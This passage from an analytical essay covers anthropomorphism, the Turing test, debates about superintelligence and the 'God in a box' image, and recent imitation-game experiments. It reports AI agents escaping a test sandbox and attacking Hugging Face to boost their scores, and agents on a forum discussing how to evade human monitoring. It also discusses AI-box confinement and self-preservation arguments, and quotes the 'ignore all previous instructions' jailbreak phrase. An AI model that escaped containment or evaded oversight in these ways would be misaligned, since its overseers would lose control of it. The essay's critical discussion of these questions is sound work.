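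We can therefore tell useful attributions from idle ones by checking whether they correctly predict behaviour we haven't yet seen. Someone who believes that ELIZA understands her will expect it to connect what she says about her father with what she said about her boss, and will soon be disappointed. LaMDA told Lemoine that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family. Anyone who took this as a sincere report would expect it to have friends and family, and it had none. However, a user who assumes that a programming assistant "wants" the code to pass its tests may correctly predict that it will try another repair when the first one fails.

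A chess player has reason to say that the computer wants the queen if this helps predict its moves, but successful predictions of that kind don't justify attributing every other human trait to the computer, such as a tendency to gloat.

Block's machine, Blockhead, is a harder case for Dennett. Someone who treated it as Aunt Bertha, with her opinions, could predict its replies very well for an hour, so by Dennett's standard it would seem to have beliefs. Anyone who thinks belief requires a certain kind of inner process will accept the intentional stance as convenient but deny that it reveals a mind.

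Dennett himself was wary of machines that pass for people. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, he warned that we find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards something that talks sensibly, and that even experts are susceptible. He wanted the law to treat passing off such systems as real people much as it treats counterfeiting money. This is consistent with his earlier view, because a stance that predicts well when we choose to take it can still mislead us when someone has designed a machine to provoke it.

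### The opposite mistake

A person who worries only about anthropomorphism can deny machines abilities that they have. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, describe two forms of this error. A researcher may conclude that a model lacks an ability when something incidental, such as the wording of the question, kept the model from showing it. Or the researcher may dismiss a model's success because the model used a method that people don't use.

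Andrew Lampinen found an example of the first error in research on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Earlier work had suggested that language models handled these sentences less reliably than people, but only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, containing much less than the human training, they did better than the people had. The original comparison had measured the difference in preparation as well as any difference in ability.

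The second error is harder to identify because the method sometimes does matter. Block was right that a stored table wouldn't be intelligent, however good its answers. But the models that add by combining rotations do compute the sum, so the fact that children learn a different method isn't by itself a reason to say the models can't add. A critic needs to show that the method fails somewhere, for instance on longer numbers.

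The Turing test builds a form of anthropocentrism into its rules, as the cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined an island where the only flying things people had ever seen were seagulls. Two philosophers there propose that a machine can fly if nobody watching a radar screen can distinguish it from a seagull. Anything that passes this test can certainly fly, but an aeroplane, a helicopter and a bat would all fail, so the test detects only seagull flight. French thought that the Turing test similarly detects only human intelligence, shaped by a human culture.

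French supported this with questions that expose what he called the subcognitive level, the network of unconscious associations people form by living in the world. An interrogator might ask the players to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a new breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people have never heard these words but feel at once that neither would do. The interrogator could collect ratings from many people beforehand and see which player's answers were closer to theirs. French believed that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could answer such questions convincingly, however intelligent it was otherwise.

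Language models weaken the last step of French's argument, because they learn from text that contains many traces of people's associations. A model may have learned that "flug" sounds heavy and comic without having eaten cereal or seen a film. Experiments can measure whether models match human ratings closely enough to escape detection. French's main point doesn't depend on the result, since a machine that reasoned brilliantly but had no feeling for English nonsense words would still fail.

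Turing had already allowed that a machine might think and still fail his test, so French's argument doesn't refute him. It does show a drawback of the hidden human, the feature Proudfoot values. The human gives the interrogator something to compare the machine with, which controls for the habit of seeing minds everywhere. But the human also sets the standard, so every difference counts against the machine, including differences that make it more capable. A two-party test, which leaves out the hidden human, has the same problem because the interrogator still has to decide whether the partner is human.

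## The God-in-a-box picture, its defenders and its critics

A machine in Turing's game can at most pass for a person. A machine that fit the God-in-a-box image would have to do much more, and few researchers defend the whole image. Several have defended arguments that resemble parts of it, and their critics don't always distinguish those arguments from the image.

### A phrase without an author

The phrase "God in a box" has no settled author, and people use it in at least three ways. Envisioning's glossary entry *God in a Box* treats it as a thought experiment in AI safety, in which the makers of a superintelligent system isolate it from the world so that they can use its answers without being harmed. The entry gives the date 2012 but no author or source, so the date is weak evidence of where the phrase came from.

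The entrepreneur Varun Mayya gave the same name to a WhatsApp chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, as Gupta reports in *Send a Hello To 'God In A Box'*. Product Hunt's *God In A Box* listing advertised "God-level advice" on subjects from wound care to philosophy, and some reviewers found the name offensive. *The Technology That Needs to Be Illegal Right Now*, an online polemic, applies the phrase to AM, the supercomputer in a 1967 story by Harlan Ellison, which hates humanity because its vast mind is trapped in its circuits. The phrase has thus been used for a safety problem, a helpful adviser and a vengeful prisoner.

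Both halves of the phrase have a longer history. According to The Point, ancient Egyptians thought some statues had something like a soul, but only because a god inhabited them. The box appears in a role-play that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, ran in 2002. One player, according to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, played an AI trapped in a box and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out.

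People who build AI talk in similar terms. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called human-level AI "magic intelligence in the sky" (Gizmodo, *'Magic Intelligence in the Sky'*). In 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of losing control to a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). The journalist Robert Wright, in a book reviewed in *The God Test* (2026), openly compares what is coming to the Christian God, and is only half joking.

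The image also appears outside the industry. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, includes "god" among its categories, along with "library" and "lifeform". Every's *Get a Reality Check on AI* suggests two reasons for the god-like reputation: people take fluent language as a sign of intelligence, and they can't see how the models work. It recommends thinking of AI as an intern instead, which is also an anthropomorphic metaphor.

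### Five claims in one picture

The image combines five claims about advanced AI:

- It is one unified mind.
- Its knowledge has no practical limit.
- Its power has no practical limit.
- A container separates it from the world.
- It has human-like wants, such as a longing to be free or a desire to rule.

None of these follows from the others. A system might know a great deal and want nothing, like the Delphic oracle that Chen and colleagues imagined. A thousand separate programs might together be very powerful without forming one mind. Knowledge alone doesn't bring power, since a person who knows how to build a bridge still needs steel, workers and permission.

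In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans objects to packing all five into the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If we define AGI as a new life form equal to people in every way, he writes, and then presume that more computing power would make it far more intelligent and that it could break out of any controls, we have assumed the danger we set out to prove. He compares this to the medieval theologian Anselm's attempt to prove that God exists from the definition of God. The complaint is fair against anyone who argues from the definition, but the people whose arguments lie behind the God-in-a-box image mostly assumed less.

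### The arguments behind the image

In 1965 Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *Is This the Singularity?*).

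In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, though he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because our existing ways of understanding human affairs would stop working, and he thought it might lead to human extinction. He thought the new intelligence might be a machine separate from people, but that it could also emerge from a computer network together with its users, or from people who had improved their own minds.

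The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He sorted superintelligent systems by what they do. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues broad aims in the world without waiting for orders. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already studied how people might control and use an oracle.

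The oracle attracts people because it seems unable to act. Yudkowsky remarks in *Dreams of Friendliness* that someone proposes it "every now and then". But *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that an oracle's owners could use it for selfish or destructive ends, and that its answers might themselves be dangerous. Researchers who have studied confinement generally doubt that it would be enough to safely contain a system far more capable than its keepers.

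| Claim in the image | Good's machine | Vinge's singularity | Bostrom's oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unified mind | Not needed: several machines could share the design work | Not needed: a network of computers and people might do | One system gives the answers, however many parts it has |
| Unlimited knowledge | Not needed: more ability than any person is enough | Not needed: more than human is enough | Not needed: far more than human is enough |
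| Unlimited power | Not needed: it must only be able to design better machines | Not needed | Not needed: people act on its answers |
| A container | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, in that it acts only by answering |
| Human-like wants | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

These arguments require only that an AI have an advantage over people, not that it be omniscient or omnipotent. A chess program can beat the world champion without having worked out every possible game. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a LessWrong post, gives the larger example of an AI that could do whatever 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people could do, working together at 100 times human speed. It would be far more capable than any human organisation, even though it would not know everything and couldn't predict events that depend on chance. The example doesn't show that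 anyone can build such a system, or when.

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence could be dangerous without resembling us. According to his orthogonality thesis, a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so high intelligence wouldn't guarantee decent values. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, systems with many different goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and their own continued operation. A chess program, for example, has no feelings about its queen but protects it because losing it makes winning less likely. The danger therefore requires something that works like a goal, but not ambition, resentment or a wish to be free.

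But the chess program doesn't try to stop its owner from switching it off, because nothing in its calculations represents the owner or the switch. To behave as Bostrom fears, a system would need to take account of the world outside its task, including itself, and plan over long periods. Critics can reasonably ask for evidence that a particular system does both.

### Whether intelligence would explode

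Good assumed that each generation of machines would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. Bostrom made the assumption easier to examine by treating the speed of improvement as a ratio. If I is a system's capability, then

dI/dt = W ÷ D,

where W is the amount of skilled work going into the improvement and D is the difficulty of making further progress, which Bostrom called "recalcitrance". Suppose that the system does all the work on itself, so that W equals I, and that both I and D start at 1. The outcome then depends on how quickly the difficulty grows.

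| How the difficulty changes (invented cases) | Formula for capability | Capability after 5 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | I = eᵗ | 148 |
| It grows in step with capability | I = 1 + t | 6 |
| It grows with the square of capability | I = √(1 + 2t) | 3.3 |

In all three cases the system improves itself and starts at the same speed, but only the first is an explosion. Good showed that machines might take over designing machines, but he did not show how hard that work becomes.

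François Chollet, the engineer who later created the ARC series of reasoning tests, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that self-improvement quickly becomes hard. He noted that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods for making more. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly steady even while the number of scientists and their resources grew exponentially. The easier discoveries come first, coordination takes more effort as a field grows, and improving one part of a system exposes a bottleneck in another.

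Chollet also denied that intelligence is a quantity inside a brain that an engineer could turn up. He argued that a human brain works well in a human body and a human culture, and that most of what a clever person can do depends on language, books and tools that other people made. He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem has little bearing on the real world, which has regularities that a good general method can exploit. He argued that only humans have been to the moon, although chimpanzees live on the same planet and have broadly similar bodies.

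Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, because nobody needs a machine that is good at every conceivable problem, most of which are random. His comparison with chimpanzees also shows that differences between brains can matter enormously, although humans needed many thousands of years of cultural development before they could land on the moon. Neither reply refutes Chollet's observation about bottlenecks. But that observation doesn't establish that machine research would slow down in the same way, since a software researcher, unlike a human scientist, could be copied and run faster.

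According to *Is This the Singularity?*, Anthropic reports that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. This suggests that machines do a growing share of the work, W, although writing code is only part of research and people may still choose what to build. The figure doesn't show how quickly the other half of the ratio, the difficulty D, is rising.

### Whether capability would bring power

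Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to inferring power from intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human direction. They argue that people became powerful mainly through technology rather than bigger brains, and that we should worry about and try to control the ability to change the world.

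They distinguish what a laboratory invents from the products companies make with it, and both from adoption, which is slow. Prospect reports their view that AI will take decades, not months, to transform most fields, even if language models keep improving quickly. Hospitals have tried AI systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, but these often fail in real use. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected because many unusual situations occur on roads, such as a box falling off the lorry in front. A car needs experience of these events, which are rare.

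This is a strong objection to unlimited power. An intelligent system can't deduce how a particular hospital works, and it has to wait for experiments and other people's decisions just as we do. The objection is weaker where a system can act without anyone choosing to adopt it. A hospital can refuse to install a program that makes bad predictions, but it has no such choice about a program that attacks its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat such an attack as a problem for ordinary defences, which may be correct, but that depends on the defenders keeping up.

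Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, argues more broadly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. He was responding in September 2026 to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years. Newport thinks that many key innovations are missing and that making language models larger won't supply them. When the companies reply that their models will find the missing ideas themselves, he says, they are repeating a notion from the 1960s that lets them avoid the technical details.

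Good's argument does leave out the technical details, but its age doesn't make it wrong. One of Newport's readers objected that early in 2026 leading models had scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, and that by September they had completely solved it. The organisers tested the best model on two set-ups, and it completely solved the test on only one of them. The rapid improvement still makes it risky to assume that the missing innovations are far away.

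Another reader, who works on the safety of superintelligence, commented on an earlier post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He agrees with Newport that language models won't lead to superintelligence, but he doesn't think this is a reason to stop discussing it, because a different kind of AI might. Newport himself stresses that AI includes much more than language models, such as systems that drive cars and win at games. That helps his case against panic over a few companies, but it makes it harder to infer the limits of AI from the limits of language models. His argument supports conclusions about the next few years much better than conclusions about what is possible.

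### Who gains by the story

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that the idea of superintelligence serves the people who promote it. He says executives warn that AI might destroy humanity, present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to build it, and use this to argue for huge investment, light regulation and control by a few firms. He asks "who benefits from making us believe" that AGI is coming.

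As evidence, O'Sullivan cites Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, which he thinks ordinary business results couldn't justify. He also notes that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff who had joined to help humanity threatened to leave unless he came back, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Governments, he says, concentrate on hypothetical disasters and neglect warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls and moderators traumatized by viewing violent material to train AI filters.

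Others make some of the same arguments as O'Sullivan. The AI Now Institute says in *The AGI Mythology* that claims about AGI's transformative effects are central to the companies' sales pitch to investors. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the political and economic risks. He shares O'Sullivan's priorities but not his low opinion of the technology's prospects, since he expects AI to be unlike earlier waves of automation.

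O'Sullivan's evidence about governments is mixed. One of his main examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked almost a year before the essay appeared. He also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms. These examples show that officials took an interest in future systems, but not that workers would have been better protected without that interest.

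O'Sullivan traces the story partly to Turing, who he says turned intelligence into something that could be "measured, ranked and ultimately outdone by machines". This describes later tests better than the imitation game. The game has no scale above the human level, and a machine that showed superhuman ability would reveal that it was a machine. The idea of machines surpassing people came from Good.

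An executive's claim that AGI is near is poor evidence if his company is worth more when investors believe it. But Good published his argument fifty years before OpenAI existed, and its strength doesn't depend on who repeats it. O'Sullivan credits Bostrom with organising incoherent fears into "a rigorous framework", and mainly objects to what happened to the ideas once companies and governments took them up.

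The companies' behaviour has since become harder to explain by profit alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers have asked governments, rivals and outside bodies to restrain the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. O'Sullivan could answer that a company may ask for rules to look responsible or to hold back competitors. That is possible, but if both racing ahead and asking to slow down count as signs of self-interest, it is hard to see what behaviour would count against the theory.

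Newport and O'Sullivan both dismiss the companies' claims but disagree about their motives. Newport accepts that OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public may have affected its conduct. But he says that the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he believes that a sincere commitment to futurist ideas explains their most irresponsible behaviour. If he is right, that commitment could make them more reckless than a desire for profit would.

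### The same charge from both sides

People who fear superintelligence and people who dismiss it accuse each other of anthropomorphism. In a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky used the charge to argue that AI may be dangerous. He recalled old magazine covers on which a monster from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had apparently assumed that a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would find human women attractive. Yudkowsky thought people make the same mistake when they expect an advanced AI to be kind, or to rebel out of resentment.

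Yudkowsky argued that the range of possible minds is far wider than the range of human ones. First Things' *Singin the Android Blues* (2009) quotes his suggestion that two AIs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Humans share an evolved brain design, so we can usually guess what another person wants by imagining ourselves in their place. This method might fail completely with an AI. The danger he had in mind was indifference, since a system that neither loved nor hated us might still use the materials we depend on for something else.

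He also warned that we tend to picture intelligence as a line from a village idiot to Einstein, because those are the differences we notice in daily life. On a scale that included mice and chimpanzees, the two men would be almost side by side. An AI might therefore seem stupid for a long time and then pass both very quickly.

The writer at First Things drew a different lesson from the petunia sentence and was astonished by the hubris of researchers who hoped to design benevolent goals for such alien minds. The objection also applies to confident predictions of disaster. If AI minds could be almost anything, their strangeness alone gives us no reason to expect them to harm us. Yudkowsky needs a further argument, such as instrumental convergence, to say what very different systems would have in common.

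In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao uses the charge of anthropomorphism to argue that the special dangers attributed to AI are imaginary. He accepts that AI carries ordinary engineering risks, such as drones that kill more efficiently or a faulty update that disables a fleet of cars. He blames the special fears on "hyperanthropomorphism", his term for taking vaguely understood human traits, such as intelligence, sentience and intention, adding "super" to them and attributing the result to a machine.

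Rao uses a bus timetable to argue that looking ahead is only one ingredient of what we call intelligence. If intelligence meant thinking many moves ahead, a printed timetable that lists 1,000 departures would be smarter than a person who couldn't memorise it. He complains that people treated the success of a Go-playing program as proof that general superintelligence makes sense.

Rao then sets two conditions for a real "God AI". First, the system must have experiences, or, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there must be something it is like to be the system. Second, its experience must connect it with reality more fully than ours does. Rao says that nearly everyone argues about the second condition without establishing the first.

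Rao doesn't rule out machine experience in principle. He imagines engineers replacing a salamander's neurons one at a time with silicon circuits that do the same job, and sees no good reason why its experience must disappear along the way. But he thinks experience develops when a creature with a body learns to tell itself apart from the world around it. An infant's confused sensations come from a real world that it can gradually make sense of. GPT-3, one of the leading models when Rao wrote, learned from text scraped from the internet, which he regards as a junk heap that isn't coherently about anything. He thinks a robot with a body might do better, but that it is about as likely to lead to a God AI as ghosts are to be real.

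The timetable is a good reply to people who extend a graph of one narrow ability and call the result superintelligence. The condition about experience is much harder to defend. A virus spreads without feeling anything, and a chess program wins without enjoying the game. Rao agrees that unfeeling things can be dangerous but classes them as ordinary risks. But a system that works out how to get round its operators' precautions would be a new kind of engineering problem whether or not it had experiences. In Dennett's terms, we could predict its behaviour from the intentional stance without settling what it is like to be the system.

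A reader made a similar reply to Rao, asking whether he believed that nobody will ever build a capable AI with a body, that such an AI would certainly not want to crush humanity, or that it certainly couldn't. The reader rejected all three because "never" is a long time, nobody knows how to guarantee what the system would aim at, and engineers might eventually run billions of copies of a brilliant mind at 100 times human speed. The reply shows that Rao's conclusion needs more support than a criticism of loose language, but it gives little reason to think that any of this will happen soon.

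Another reader came closer to reconciling the two sides. He suggested that the imagined superintelligence is a monster made from selected human traits, with our determination to reach goals but none of our empathy. He compared it to the creature in the film *Alien*, which he took to represent ruthless capitalism. He added that such monsters could be real dangers even though people invented them from their own fears. An idea that comes from human psychology may still be true or false, and this applies equally to hopes of a benevolent adviser.

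### Agents outside the box

Rao, Yudkowsky and the defenders of oracles all discussed systems that hardly existed when they wrote. Many of today's systems don't fit the image because they act. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, that it uses step by step to complete a task. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper* predicted much less demand for oracles than for agents. The biophysicist Gregory Stock describes a similar commercial pressure in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, where he says that AI companies exist to bring AI into important processes as quickly as possible.

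In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Is This the Singularity?* reports that they coordinated the attack to get better test scores. As in the God-in-a-box picture, the agents escaped from a container. But the incident involved many agents rather than one, did not require unlimited knowledge or power, and was aimed at better scores rather than freedom.

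Newport blames the company, comparing the experiment to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this sort, but not extinction. One of his readers thought this too comforting, because large groups of agents act so quickly that people might be unable to repair banking or communications systems in time. The harms they both expect would not require a godlike AI.

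Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, quickly attracted more than a million members, according to Gray (2026) in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*. The agents discussed how to avoid human monitoring, considered forming a trade union and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Gray notes that some people suspected human interference. Even without it, the posts would be weak evidence that the agents had human-like wants, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing about unions, religions and rebellious robots.

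A large group of smaller minds might still outperform any individual. Bostrom called this collective superintelligence, and the economist Glen Weyl thinks people have had it for thousands of years. Weyl told an audience at Harvard that superintelligence is best understood as a collective system that regulates itself, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). He and Bostrom differ about how worried to be, but both allow for superintelligence without a single mind.

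## What the imitation experiments found

Researchers have run Turing's imitation game with computer programs many times. For decades the programs nearly always lost. Language models have done much better in some experiments and no better in others. Interrogators in one experiment judged a model, rather than a real person, to be the human in almost three-quarters of its games, while those in another correctly identified the machine in 36 games out of 37.

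### Competitions before language models

The Loebner Prize, an annual competition that ran from 1991 to 2019, ended without a program that passed. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers varied the length of the games between 5 and 25 minutes and offered a silver medal for a program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test. Nobody won the silver medal. The bronze went to the best entry, so a program could win bronze without fooling many judges.

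Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that fooled 33% of the judges at a 2014 event, benefited from its persona, as later programs would. Its developers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that this made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. A boy writing in a foreign language can misunderstand a question or know nothing about politics without seeming like a machine. The 33% therefore partly reflects the judges' low expectations.

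### Five minutes with a person and a machine

The best-known result comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the hidden human.

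The interrogator saw a split screen with a conversation on each side, one with a person and one with a machine. The interrogator wrote first, the players took turns, and no message could exceed 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that speed wouldn't give it away. After five minutes at most, the interrogator chose which player was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Participants didn't find out after each round whether they had been right. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages, so a machine typically had to write at most about four short replies.

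Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. They gave GPT-4.5 and Llama two different prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as which courses the undergraduates could take. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this character and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study.

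The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
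| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA served as a check that the interrogators were trying. If they had chosen at random, every machine, including ELIZA, would have won about half its games. ELIZA won far fewer, so random guessing can't explain the other results.

ELIZA's score also shows that Turing's forecast is a low standard when people use it as a pass mark. The 1960s program won 27% of its five-minute games with Prolific workers as interrogators, close to the 30% in the forecast.

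GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona as without it. Someone could object that the prompt's writers supplied the human manner and the model only followed directions. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, ELIZA included, and that a language model with no prompt would identify itself as an AI. They add that developers could train the same manner into a model and then drop the prompt. This is a good answer to the claim that prompted models don't count, but the plain prompt had already given the models the goal, and they did not work out how to achieve it. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

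Jones and Bergen released the five-minute results as a preprint in 2025. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 adds a third study, in which every game lasted fifteen minutes. By then OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt, along with Llama and ELIZA. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation.

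GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games, or 59%, which Jones and Bergen call marginally above chance after correcting for multiple statistical tests. Llama won 84 of 151 games, or 56%, which did not differ significantly from chance, and ELIZA won 17%. So the five-minute limit doesn't fully explain the results of the short games, though neither model came near GPT-4.5's 73%.

### What the interrogators asked

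The interrogators in the five-minute games mostly made small talk, whereas Turing's sample questions were about sonnets, chess and long sums. Jones and Bergen sorted the conversations by the interrogator's strategy, counting a game once for each strategy used.

| What the interrogator did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Made small talk about daily life or personal details | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences | 50% |
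| Asked directly whether the player was human | 19% |
| Tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the game's screen | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning, including current events | 12% |

Few interrogators tried the two most effective strategies, which were typing something strange, such as random letters, and attempting a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model abandon its prompt. Interrogators did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences such as being in love, a subject that models' training data covers extensively. Jones and Bergen point out that the interrogators who used the better strategies may simply have been more skilful, in which case the same strategies would help others less.

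The reasons people gave for their verdicts were also mostly about manner. They cited the player's writing style, such as a typing error, in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Others said they could "just tell". A player's lack of knowledge "that any AI should know" was among the most accurate reasons. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to pass as human, and modern interrogators do treat ignorance as a sign of humanity.

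Such expectations explain the odd result at the bottom of the table, where GPT-4o won no more games than ELIZA, a far less capable program. Many people who judged ELIZA to be human did so because it didn't behave as they thought an AI would. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". GPT-4o, which had no persona to disguise it, presumably sounded like the polite assistant they expected. The win rate can't be a measure of intelligence if it puts these two programs level.

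Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures how humanlike a machine seems and is at most indirectly related to intelligence. But they deny that GPT-4.5 won by superficial tricks such as slang. In a three-party game a machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it, so they argue that superficial features could make a machine lose but could not by themselves make it win. This doesn't follow, because an interrogator who judges only by superficial features, such as spelling, will choose whichever player seems more human on those features.

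### Why 73% is not indistinguishability

An interrogator who cannot tell the two players apart can only guess, which gives the machine a win rate of 50%. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and ELIZA won 23%, both far from 50%, so the interrogators' choices contained a good deal of information about which player was the machine. Someone who bet against the interrogator in every GPT-4.5 game would have been right 73% of the time.

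Psychologists measure how well people tell two things apart with a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It extends the simple model of the three-party game in which the interrogator gives each player a score for seeming human and picks the higher one. Suppose that the scores vary from game to game in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of player. Then d′ is the average human score minus the average machine score. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2, so

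share of correct choices = Φ(d′ ÷ √2), and d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(share of correct choices),

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given point and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Interrogators correctly identified the human in 27% of GPT-4.5's games with the persona. Since Φ⁻¹(0.27) is about −0.613,

d′ ≈ 1.414 × (−0.613) ≈ −0.87.

The minus sign means that interrogators labelled the players the wrong way round. On average, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the human player did, by almost 0.9 standard deviations. The other values below come from applying the same formula to the rounded results.

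| Machine | Interrogators correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, 5 minutes | 77% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt, 5 minutes | 64% | 0.51 |
| An indistinguishable machine | 50% | 0 |
| Llama with persona, 5 minutes | 44% | −0.21 |
| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 41% | −0.32 |
| GPT-4.5 with persona, 5 minutes | 27% | −0.87 |

By this measure, interrogators distinguished GPT-4.5 from a person almost as well as they distinguished ELIZA from one. The exact values depend on the assumption that scores are bell-shaped, but even without it, a win rate far from 50% shows that the machine and the person were distinguishable.

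Llama's 56%, which UC San Diego describes as statistically indistinguishable from the humans, averages two different results. Prolific workers picked Llama as the human in 65% of its games, significantly more than half, while undergraduates did so in 45%. With only 108 undergraduate games, the margin of error runs from about 36% to 55%, so the undergraduate result is compatible with either exact equality or a clear loss for Llama.

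Whether these models passed depends on what a pass requires. If it requires only that interrogators can't reliably identify the human, GPT-4.5 passed easily. Jones and Bergen preregistered this as their main hypothesis, and they tested whether each win rate was significantly below 50%, not whether it was close to it. A machine that won every game would therefore pass, even though the interrogators' choices would clearly distinguish it from a person.

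Jones and Bergen answer this objection by noting that people differ too. If two humans played each other, one might usually win because of their personality or writing style. A machine that beats most people would then resemble an unusually convincing person, just as a machine might write better poems than most people do. They also suggest that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

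This is a reasonable defence, but the studies' data can't test it. Showing that a 73% win rate falls within the human range would require knowing how often individual people win against other people. Every game in the studies paired a human with a machine, and each person was the hidden human in only a few games. If some people also won about 73% of the time against other people, GPT-4.5 would be as easy to tell from the average person as those people are. Even then, interrogators would be comparing each player with their idea of how humans write, which may change as they grow used to chatbots.

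### A game without a time limit

Temtsin, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot and their colleagues object that none of the experiments reported as passes followed Turing's instructions. They ran two versions of the game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In 37 games, a computer tried to pass as a human, and in another 37, a man tried to pass as a woman. The man-and-woman games set the standard for judging the computer, as Copeland's reading of Turing's 1950 paper requires.

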